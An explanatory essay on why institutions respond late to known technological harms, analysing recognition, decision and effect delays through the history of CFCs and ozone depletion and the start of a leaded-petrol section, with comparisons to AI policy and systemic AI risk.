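# Why institutions respond late to technological harms whose causes are known, and whether AI will follow the pattern

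## What counts as a delayed response

A response to a technological harm is delayed when years or decades pass between a credible warning that a technology may harm people or the environment and action that reduces the harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen histories of such delays. The agency asked specialists to date the first warnings about each hazard and trace how governments and firms responded. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898, and the first about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, from 1974. In the preface, the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote that a lack of political will seemed to have mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

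*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares present calls for "evidence-based" rules on artificial intelligence (AI) with the arguments over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when demands for more evidence served to delay regulation. How far the comparison holds depends on which part of the earlier responses was slow.

### Two claims about delay

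Accounts of late regulation often conflate the claim that institutions wait for causal proof before they act with the claim that they remain slow to act once they have it. If the delay comes from waiting for proof, governments should act on weaker evidence. But better evidence may change very little if institutions are slow even when they have proof.

Some rules took effect before scientists accepted the cause, which counts against the waiting claim. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), counted five such precautionary actions among the 34 case studies in the agency's two volumes, including France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho. Other rules followed soon after proof, which counts against the slowness claim. Gee listed three hazards on which regulators moved promptly once they had human evidence: the synthetic hormone DES, the plastics ingredient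 vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. For each, between four and seven cases of rare cancer or of reduced sperm were enough. These counts don't show how often regulators act early or promptly, because the collection leans towards late responses. The agency acknowledged in its introduction to the 2013 volume that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

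Medicines give a larger sample, in which regulators and manufacturers seldom waited for strong evidence but still took years to act. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked up the best evidence available before each withdrawal. For 330 of the products (71%), it consisted of case reports, which describe individual patients and fall well short of proof. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose side effects were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any faster after those reports. These figures are a limited test of whether institutions respond slowly to known harms, because the time is counted from the first report rather than from proof, and some of it may have gone into gathering further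 reports. The sample also leaves out harmful drugs that were never withdrawn.

### Four dates and three delays

Four dates make both claims testable. The table defines them and gives an invented example, a solvent in flooring glue.

| Date | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The first credible published or official statement that a technology may cause a particular harm | 1970: a physician reports nerve damage in floor layers |
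| Established cause | The relevant scientific assessment, official inquiry or court accepts the causal link | 1982: a government inquiry accepts that the solvent is to blame |
| First binding rule | A law, treaty, regulation or court order obliges someone to reduce the harm | 1985: a regulation limits the solvent |
| Measured fall in harm | Measurements find less exposure or less harm | 1993: surveys find less solvent in workers' blood |

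The *recognition delay*, from early warning to established cause, was 12 years in this case. The *decision delay*, from established cause to the first binding rule, was 3 years. The *effect delay*, from that rule to the measured fall, was 8 years. The total was 23 years between the physician's report and the improvement.

If the regulator had instead limited the solvent in 1976, on suspicion, and exposure had fallen by 1984, the inquiry would still have reported in 1982. The decision delay would then be minus 6 years, and the total would drop to 12 − 6 + 8 = 14 years. A negative decision delay is direct evidence against the waiting claim, while a long positive one supports the slowness claim. A long recognition delay is harder to interpret, because the science may have been difficult, nobody may have paid for it, or a manufacturer may have obstructed it.

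Two of the dates need some care. The first binding rule may apply in only one place. Of the 462 medicines, 179 left the market in only one country. Exposure can also fall long before disease does. Asbestos cancers appear so long after people breathe the dust that decades of illness were already in the "pipeline", as the European Environment Agency's 2001 preface put it, before anyone could have stopped further exposure. The effect delay may therefore be a generation longer when measured by deaths than by dust levels.

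### Who decides that a cause is established

The date when a cause counts as established depends on who decides. If a court in the glue case had accepted the link in 1975, recognition would have taken 5 years and the decision 10. By the inquiry's date, recognition took 12 years and the decision 3. The total is 23 years either way, but most of the delay is due to the government by the court's date and to the science by the inquiry's.

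Real cases have the same ambiguity. In 2001 the European Environment Agency classed asbestos as a known risk from 1965, but in 2013 Gee gave the year as 1930. The dates probably differ partly because they refer to different diseases. The 2001 entry covers lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, as well as respiratory disease. The agency dates the identification of asbestosis, the scarring of the lungs, to 1906–1929, decades earlier than that of either cancer. So a claim that a cause was "established" has to specify which harm it refers to and who judged the cause to be established.

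It also has to specify a level of proof. In its 2001 conclusions the agency described a range from "reasonable grounds for concern", the European Commission's test for precaution, to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. The choice of level determines who suffers from a mistake, so the agency called it a political decision. Gee later attached approximate probabilities to the levels, adapting a scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had used.

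| Strength of evidence | Approximate probability | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90–99% | Most criminal law ("beyond all reasonable doubt") |
| Strong | 65–90% | Trade restrictions to protect health under World Trade Organization rules |
| Moderate | 33–65% | Much civil law ("balance of probabilities"); the Commission's "reasonable grounds for concern" |
| Weak | 10–33% | Precautionary action under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law ("scientific suspicion of risk") |
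| Very weak | 1–10% | Household fire insurance |

The bands are illustrative, so their exact figures shouldn't be relied on, but they show that people routinely act on evidence far weaker than scientists need to call something a cause. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made the same point in a 1965 paper that Gee quotes. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little is lost if the suspicion is wrong, and fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil. Only very strong evidence would justify making people give up cigarettes or the food they like.

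Readers get confused when they mix up the levels. Interphone, a 13-country study of mobile phones and brain cancer, found suggestions of a raised risk among the heaviest users, but biases in the study ruled out a causal conclusion. The BBC and the *Telegraph* each reported half of this finding on the same day in 2010. The BBC said there was no proof of a cancer risk, and the *Telegraph* said that half an hour's use a day increases the risk.

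### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and precaution

Levels of proof grade the evidence for a harm that somebody already has in mind. In its 2001 conclusions, the European Environment Agency also distinguishes three states of knowledge. Under *risk*, people know both the possible harm and its probability, as with asbestos once the studies had been done. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible harm but not its probability. The agency's example is feeding antibiotics to farm animals, which could breed resistance to those drugs in people, though nobody could say how likely that was. Under *ignorance*, they don't know what the harm would be and so can't estimate its probability, as with CFCs before 1974.

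A delay starts at the early warning, so the period of ignorance before it doesn't count. Nobody was slow to respond to ozone depletion in 1960, because no one had yet warned of it. During ignorance, institutions can still take general precautions by monitoring health and the environment over long periods, treating persistent chemicals with suspicion, and avoiding dependence on one material for everything.

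The *precautionary principle* is the view that serious possible harm can justify action before the cause is fully established. In terms of the four dates, this means a negative decision delay can be justified. Official versions of the principle have different requirements. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The European Commission's version of 2000 requires a preliminary scientific evaluation that finds reasonable grounds for concern. The agency's own working definition also requires decision-makers to weigh the pros and cons of both action and inaction, and to consider who bears them.

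Opponents of the precautionary principle object that it permits action without any evidence. They cite a ministerial declaration on the North Sea that calls for action even where there is "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Gee replies that the phrase concerns *proof* of a link, and that every responsible use of the principle still needs a plausible one. This answers the objection about evidence but leaves open how plausible the link must be, and the European Environment Agency itself conceded in 2001 that too much precaution leads to lost innovation and abandoned research.

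### Collingridge's dilemma

Precaution is harder when people cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is still small, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that they usually cannot. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, firms have built plants, customers have formed habits and many people have a stake in keeping things as they are, so control is slow and expensive. This problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, can cause long delays even if no one behaves badly. The early lack of knowledge lengthens the recognition delay, and the later difficulty of making changes lengthens the decision and effect delays.

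Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable despite the dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, a quality called corrigibility, and keeping several technical options open so that no single one becomes indispensable. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

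The dilemma is too strong if taken literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of mainly environmental regulation, treats it as a tension between knowledge and control that some cases largely escape. For example, a new machine that burns fuel may do harm through fumes regulators already understand, so they need not wait for experience with the machine. A familiar material can also turn out to do harm in a way nobody had noticed, as CFCs did. The article concludes that a newly identified mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. This conclusion rests on one scholar's sorting of well-known cases, so outside environmental policy it is a hypothesis to test.

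AI policy has its own version of the problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The dilemma is that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that bad rules can become entrenched too.

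### AI-enabled systemic failure

An *AI-enabled systemic failure* is harm that spreads through a shared market, institution or infrastructure because of faulty behavior in one widely used AI system or many interacting ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes four possible sources: a single widely adopted model, several models that fail together, a model built into a large online platform, and a model built into an institution such as a court or a bank.

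In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), trading agents that run on large language models can each do well when tested alone and still fail as a group, because they share hidden assumptions and so make the same mistakes at the same time. A standard statistical formula shows why adding more agents doesn't protect against this. If *n* agents make errors of equal variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. With 1,000 agents, this is 0.1% of a single agent's variance if their errors are independent, but about 30% if the correlation is 0.3, and adding more agents can never bring it below 30%. The paper shows the failure only in simulation and leaves the effect of adding agents to later tests.

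The halt to flights across the United States in November 2026 falls outside the definition, at least on the official account. The failure spread through shared infrastructure, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), officials blamed a data overload and a newly installed router, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the aviation agency's new AI tool had played no role. Four days after the halt, Duffy also said that the root cause was still unclear. If an inquiry traced the failure to an AI system, the event would meet the definition.

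Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs each of six possible AI catastrophes with a historical precedent. Chin pairs environmental harm from AI's energy use with ozone depletion, because in both cases the damage reaches people who had no part in the transaction. Chin pairs gradual loss of control, in which reliance on AI slowly weakens a society until a shock causes a catastrophe, with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped drive American share prices down and back up within half an hour.

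Neither comparison by itself shows that AI harms will meet a delayed response. Chin chose the precedents because they resemble the AI risks in how the harm arises, and draws no conclusion from them about how quickly institutions respond. Even when a new harm arises in much the same way as an old one, the regulators responsible for it can have quite different powers, evidence and opponents.

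## Ozone depletion, 1974 to the present

Ozone depletion is often seen as an exception to the pattern of late response, because governments agreed on a global treaty against CFCs before scientists had settled what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. But the treaty came 13 years after the first warning. Whether the response was prompt or slow depends on which warning, proof and rule are used to measure the delay.

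### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometers up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Chemists developed the first chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s to replace refrigerants such as ammonia, which are toxic or flammable. CFCs are neither, because they are chemically stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere.

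Air currents carry them there, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a text from 1995 by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme. Once the molecules rise above most of the ozone, nothing shields them from high-energy ultraviolet light, and it splits off a chlorine atom. For CFC-11, one of the two most widely used CFCs, the reaction is:

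CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The net result is O₃ + O → 2O₂. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again, so it acts as a catalyst. By a common estimate, one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. For much of that time it is bound in compounds that don't attack ozone. Chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl) and, as ClO, with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Over most of the world these two compounds hold the bulk of the chlorine, which limits the damage.

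Antarctica is different. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, and the air gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into two chlorine atoms. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce at these heights, so the ordinary cycle would run slowly, but with so much ClO about, pairs of ClO molecules can do without them:

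ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

The net reaction here is 2O₃ → 3O₂, which destroys most of the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. The 1974 theory included the ordinary cycle but not the cloud reactions, so nobody using it predicted an ozone hole.

CFCs also leave the air very slowly. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) lists atmospheric lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the other common CFC. If a gas decays exponentially with lifetime τ, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/τ). So of the gas that escaped from spray cans in 1974, about 37% of the CFC-11 and 60% of the CFC-12 would still be in the air in 2026.

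### The warning and the aerosol bans

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974. It drew little response until they presented it at a meeting of the American Chemical Society later that year and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Some consumers then boycotted spray cans. In 1975 the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the WMO issued the first international warning about ozone loss.

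DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told a congressional hearing in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making the compounds if credible scientific evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It set no date and did not specify who would judge the evidence or how strong it had to be. Russell Peterson, who had worked for DuPont for 26 years and chaired President Ford's Council on Environmental Quality, wanted a lower standard of evidence. Willi and colleagues recount that in September 1976 he said, "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty," and called for immediate regulation.

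That same month the US National Academy of Sciences accepted that CFCs were likely to reduce ozone, though it advised waiting up to two years before regulating them. American agencies banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden also phased them out. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss that could be attributed to CFCs, so these governments were acting on laboratory chemistry and computer models.

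The bans were also comparatively easy. Aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps and roll-on sticks. Refrigeration, insulating foam and electronics cleaning had no such ready replacements, and Willi and colleagues note that growth in these and other uses offset the reductions from the bans. Most other countries did less. NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, another part of the 1995 publication, records that the European Community agreed in 1980 not to expand its capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 and called for a 30% cut in their use in spray cans by 1982. European plants had spare capacity at the time, so output could still grow under the limit.

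By 1984 the science also seemed less alarming. The National Academy's estimate of the eventual loss of ozone rose from about 7% in 1976 to roughly 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists revised the reaction rates in the models. A government that chose to wait in 1984 could point to a predicted loss that was small, decades away and lower than earlier estimates.

Thirty-two countries adopted a research plan in 1977, and negotiations on a convention began in 1982. They ended in March 1985 with the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed its parties to cooperate on research and work towards a protocol with concrete measures, but did not limit any chemical.

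### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been thinning each spring. October values had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimeter thick at sea level.) They suspected that chlorine was the cause. Shigeru Chubachi of the Japan Meteorological Agency had reported values near 200 at Syowa station in the spring of 1982 to a symposium in Greece in 1984, but NOAA notes that scientists recognized the full significance of his data only after the British paper.

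Scientists had at least three explanations for the hole. Most thought that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. Others proposed that changing winds were bringing ozone-poor air up from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. The chemicals in the hole would differ depending on which explanation was right, so researchers went to measure the air there.

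In the southern spring of 1986, a team led by the American chemist Susan Solomon took measurements from the ground at McMurdo Station and found far more reactive chlorine than ordinary chemistry allowed and less nitrogen dioxide than the solar theory predicted. In August and September 1987, a larger expedition flew instruments from Punta Arenas, Chile, into the ozone hole. Chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the aircraft crossed into the polar vortex, and by mid-September ozone was falling where chlorine monoxide was rising. This evidence convinced most of the remaining doubters.

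Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still studying the Antarctic ozone hole. It required industrialized countries to cut their use of five CFCs from 1986 levels, first by 20% and then by 50% by the end of the century. It also froze their use of halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply. The 50% figure was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed a cut of about 95%, and the European Community, which had preferred a freeze or a small reduction.

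### Testing the popular account

Each part of the popular account of the ozone hole needs correcting. In that account, NASA's computers threw away the evidence of the hole, British scientists discovered it anyway, and alarmed governments banned CFCs.

NASA's software flagged ozone readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors but did not delete them. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* gives seasonal lows of 194 in 1979, 173 in 1982 and 154 in 1983, so the flags would have begun to accumulate over Antarctica in 1982 and 1983. The NASA scientists involved later said they noticed the cluster in 1984 and compared it with readings from a ground station at the South Pole, which were close to 300. The ground readings later turned out to be wrong, but at the time they were a good reason to suspect the satellite. The team had already submitted its findings to a conference for August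 1985 when the British paper came out. NASA's maps then showed that the thinning covered the whole continent. The delay was therefore at most about two and a half years from the first season with readings below the threshold, and the incorrect ground readings explain part of it.

The effect of the hole on the negotiators is harder to determine. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks rested on models of global ozone loss, and that the delegates left the hole aside because its cause was still in dispute. The terms of the treaty are consistent with this, since halving the output of gases that last for a century lets them go on accumulating and would have been a weak remedy for a hole that CFCs had already opened. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole nevertheless created a sense of crisis,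 which made precaution easier to defend, even if nobody cited the hole in the talks. The two accounts are compatible, since Benedick's concerns the formal arguments and Litfin's the mood in which delegates heard them. The strongest version of the popular story is wrong, however, because the Vienna Convention, with its commitment to work towards a protocol, came before the British paper.

When governments signed the treaty, only part of the expeditions' evidence had been published. Papers from the 1986 expedition, which appeared two months earlier, in July 1987, implicated chlorine but were not conclusive. NASA announced preliminary findings from the decisive aircraft measurements on 30 September 1987, two weeks after the signing, and most of the full papers followed in 1989. The negotiators therefore had a well-supported theory, a large unexplained anomaly and some early measurements that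 favored CFCs as the explanation. On the scale that Gee adapted, this evidence was probably moderate to strong, well short of proof but much more than a suspicion.

### DuPont's reversal and the tightening of the treaty

In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group accepted the idea of international limits on the growth of CFCs, but DuPont still rejected a phase-out. In early 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its promise to stop production, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions.

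On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA with other agencies, published its main conclusions. It attributed the Antarctic hole primarily to man-made chlorine and found that ozone had declined by about 2% to 3% since 1969 over a band of the Northern Hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

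The nine-day interval suggests that the panel's findings triggered the decision. But the company's interests had also changed. The treaty had already set a ceiling on its CFC business, and substitutes, which would cost more, could sell only if rules kept the cheaper CFCs off the market. DuPont was well placed to make substitutes, but before the treaty it had much less reason to invest in them. In the 1970s, chemists developed and tested HFC-134a, which later replaced CFC-12 in many refrigerators and car air conditioners, but Willi and colleagues note that no company produced it commercially until after the Montreal Protocol. The evidence doesn't show how much each motive contributed, but it does show that DuPont's promise, which sounded like a commitment to act on evidence, postponed action until scientists had measured actual harm.

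Other industries found substitutes quickly once they expected limits. According to Willi and colleagues, AT&T spent a year on research and in January 1988 announced a cleaning solution made from plant terpenes that could replace half the use of CFC-113 within a year. In May 1988 the American food-packaging industry agreed to stop using CFC-12 within a year. By January 1989 car makers and their suppliers had equipment that cut emissions from servicing air conditioners by about half.

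With the cause established and alternatives appearing, the parties repeatedly tightened the treaty. Requirements for industrialized countries quickly became stricter, as the schedules reproduced by NOAA show.

| Agreement | Main CFCs | Halons | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by the end of the 1990s | Freeze | None |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 2000 | Carbon tetrachloride out by 2000, methyl chloroform by 2005 |
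| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by the end of 1995 | Phase-out by the end of 1993 | Earlier phase-outs, a freeze on methyl bromide, and limits on HCFCs, the milder substitutes for CFCs |

The parties also set up a fund through which richer countries help developing ones switch. In 2016 they added the Kigali Amendment, which reduces HFCs, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. The treaty's original target would have been inadequate without these revisions. Its main strength was a procedure that let governments adopt weak limits on incomplete evidence and tighten them as the evidence improved.

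### Counting the delay

The warning came in 1974, and ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, so it took about 26 years for exposure to measurably begin falling. How to divide that delay depends on which finding one takes as establishing the cause and which rule one counts as the first. The National Academy accepted the general mechanism in its 1976 report, while the Ozone Trends Panel accepted in 1988 that CFCs had caused the observed loss.

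| Established cause | First binding rule | Recognition delay | Decision delay | Effect delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy, 1976 | Aerosol bans, 1978 | 2 years | 2 years | 22 years |
| National Academy, 1976 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| Ozone Trends Panel, 1988 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 14 years | −1 year | 13 years |
| Ozone Trends Panel, 1988 | Aerosol bans, 1978 | 14 years | −10 years | 22 years |

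The figures are calculated from calendar years, so the "−1 year" is really about six months, or two weeks if NASA's announcement of 30 September 1987 is taken as the proof.

The world took 13 years to respond if the count runs from the warning to the treaty, but it acted before the proof arrived if the treaty is compared with the expeditions or the panel. The response looks worst in the second row, because a leading scientific body accepted the mechanism in 1976 and no global limit followed for 11 years.

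The aerosol bans are stronger evidence than the treaty against the claim that institutions wait for proof. The bans preceded the panel by ten years, whereas the treaty preceded it by months, when the scientific case was nearly complete. But the bans are limited evidence, because they covered only a few countries and the uses of CFCs that were easiest to replace. Much of the effect delay was due to chemistry. CFCs kept leaking from old refrigerators and foam after production fell, took years to reach the polar stratosphere, and decayed slowly once there.

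### What earlier action could have achieved

Willi and colleagues estimated the effect of the delay by modeling a world that began replacing CFCs in 1975. They assumed that aerosol uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by 97% that year, that manufacturers halved the use of CFCs in closed-cell insulating foam, and that use of CFC-113 ended. In the model, better servicing cut the remaining production of the main CFCs by a quarter, and from 1980 HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, replaced a fifth of the CFC-12 in refrigeration. CFCs met the remaining demand until the treaty's actual phase-outs took effect.

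The researchers divided past production among these uses and estimated how quickly each released its gas. Aerosols emit theirs within the year, while closed-cell foam leaks for decades. From emissions and lifetimes they calculated how much of each chemical was in the air, and then combined the chemicals into a single measure, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). In simplified form:

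EESC = Σ *nᵢ* *fᵢ* *xᵢ* *aᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the concentration of chemical *i*, *nᵢ* the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in each molecule, and *fᵢ* the fraction of the chemical that has broken down in that part of the stratosphere. The weight *aᵢ* is 1 for chlorine and much higher for bromine, which destroys ozone more efficiently.

| Result of substitution from 1975 | Mid-latitudes | Polar regions |
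|---|---|---|
| Peak EESC compared with the actual peak | About 20% lower | About 30% lower |
| Year in which the real world reached that peak | About 1987 | About 1985 |
| Recovery compared with current expectations | About 20 years sooner | About 25 years sooner |

The peak would have come at about the same time but would have been lower, and global ozone loss would have stayed well below the 5% of the 1990s. An ozone hole becomes discernible at an EESC of about 2,000 parts per trillion. The polar peak would still have passed that level, so a hole would have formed, but it would have been smaller and shallower. The climate would also have benefited, because the emissions avoided between 1975 and 2000 would have been equivalent to 85 billion tons of carbon dioxide, about 16% of all the carbon dioxide emitted in those years.

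Willi and colleagues conclude that the 1974 warning came too late to prevent the ozone hole. Some of the harm was therefore due to CFC use before the warning, when the danger was unknown and use was growing rapidly. But the conclusion holds only for the substitutions they modeled, which left halons, carbon tetrachloride and other ozone-depleting chemicals unchanged and allowed many uses of CFCs to continue. A stricter policy would have lowered the peak further.

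They call their assumptions conservative, which is true of the choice of chemicals, since they excluded HFC-134a, but the timing is more optimistic. The scenario moves several techniques that industry developed in 1988 and 1989 back to the mid-1970s, and assumes that developing countries would have switched at the same time as rich ones. It also has the whole world removing CFCs from most aerosols in 1975, which the United States took until 1978 to do. The 20 and 25 years are therefore better read as estimates of what was technically possible than of what a determined government of the time would probably have achieved.

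The researchers also do not blame the governments of the time. "We are not arguing that the path taken was unreasonable," they write. In the 1970s no credible cost-benefit analysis existed, scientists did not all accept the theory, and the models predicted noticeable ozone losses only by the middle of the twenty-first century. The researchers claim only that when a pollutant is long-lived, waiting can do damage that lasts for generations, even when there are legitimate reasons to wait.

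Other researchers have modeled the "world avoided", in which governments never controlled CFCs and use kept growing. In the best-known of these studies, by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009), emissions grow by 3% a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty, fully implemented, would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million deaths from it in the United States alone. These figures show how much was at stake, but they exaggerate the effect of signing in 1987 in particular, because they are based on a scenario in which governments do nothing even as the ozone layer visibly collapses. A somewhat later treaty is a more likely alternative.

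### Recovery

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The chemicals already in the air are declining slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third relative to pre-hole levels since peaking around 2000.

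International scientific panels assess the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept their policies in place. The executive summary of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. A news article, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), gives a later date for the hole's recovery, the 2070s, but does not name the assessment the estimate comes from.

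Individual years are a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex, which kept the air cold enough for the cloud reactions over a larger area and for longer. The hole reached a maximum of 10.5 million square miles, and Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

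An exemption in the treaty still threatens recovery. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Governments had assumed that only about 0.5% of this material would escape and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are much higher. The 2022 assessment, published by NOAA, had calculated that eliminating feedstock emissions could return mid-latitude equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) to its 1980 level almost four years sooner. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research in which feedstocks and spacecraft debris together delay recovery by up to a decade.

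Governments can correct such an error only if they can detect it, and atmospheric monitoring coverage is poor in some regions, particularly in the Global South. The parties discussed new monitoring stations for these regions in Kigali in November 2026, but they could not agree on operating arrangements for the host countries and adopted no decision.

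## Leaded petrol and asbestos

Unlike CFCs, lead was widely known to be poisonous long before oil companies added it to petrol. Leaded petrol and asbestos both stayed legal for most of the twentieth century. The European Environment Agency's collection includes both as late responses, and historians know these cases unusually well because lawsuits and archives have given them access to company and government files.

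### How lead got into petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted engines that compressed the mixture of petrol and air more before igniting it, to get more power from the same fuel. But ordinary petrol burned too abruptly in these engines, a problem called "knock". In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at the company's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knock, at a cost of about a cent. Midgley later developed CFCs. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 under the name Ethyl, which avoided the word "lead".

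The first warning about leaded petrol came in October 1922, before it went on sale, when William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets and be a serious menace to health. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), recount that the director of the service's chemistry division opposed an investigation, which might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General then asked about the health effects, Midgley replied that the question had received serious consideration but that no experimental data existed.

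General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract, in 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By late summer 1924 the newly formed Ethyl Corporation had obtained a clause requiring the bureau to submit papers for "comment, criticism, and approval", which gave the company a veto over government research.

That October, five of the 49 men who made the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died and 35 others fell ill, many with tremors and hallucinations. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at plants in Dayton and in Deepwater, New Jersey. Rosner and Markowitz count at least 11 deaths at the three plants, while the figures in Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005) add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines released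 preliminary findings that cleared leaded petrol. Critics objected that the bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not build up.

The refinery deaths revealed little about the risk to the public. The workers had handled the concentrated additive, whereas motorists bought it diluted to about one part in 1,300. Any harm to the public would come slowly, through dust, and the deaths could not show what level of exposure to it was dangerous.

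### The 1925 conference and Kehoe's rule

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming convened industry, scientists and labor groups in Washington on 20 May 1925. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), he told them that no federal law let his service control shipments of the additive, even if the conference found it injurious. States and cities had the power to restrict it.

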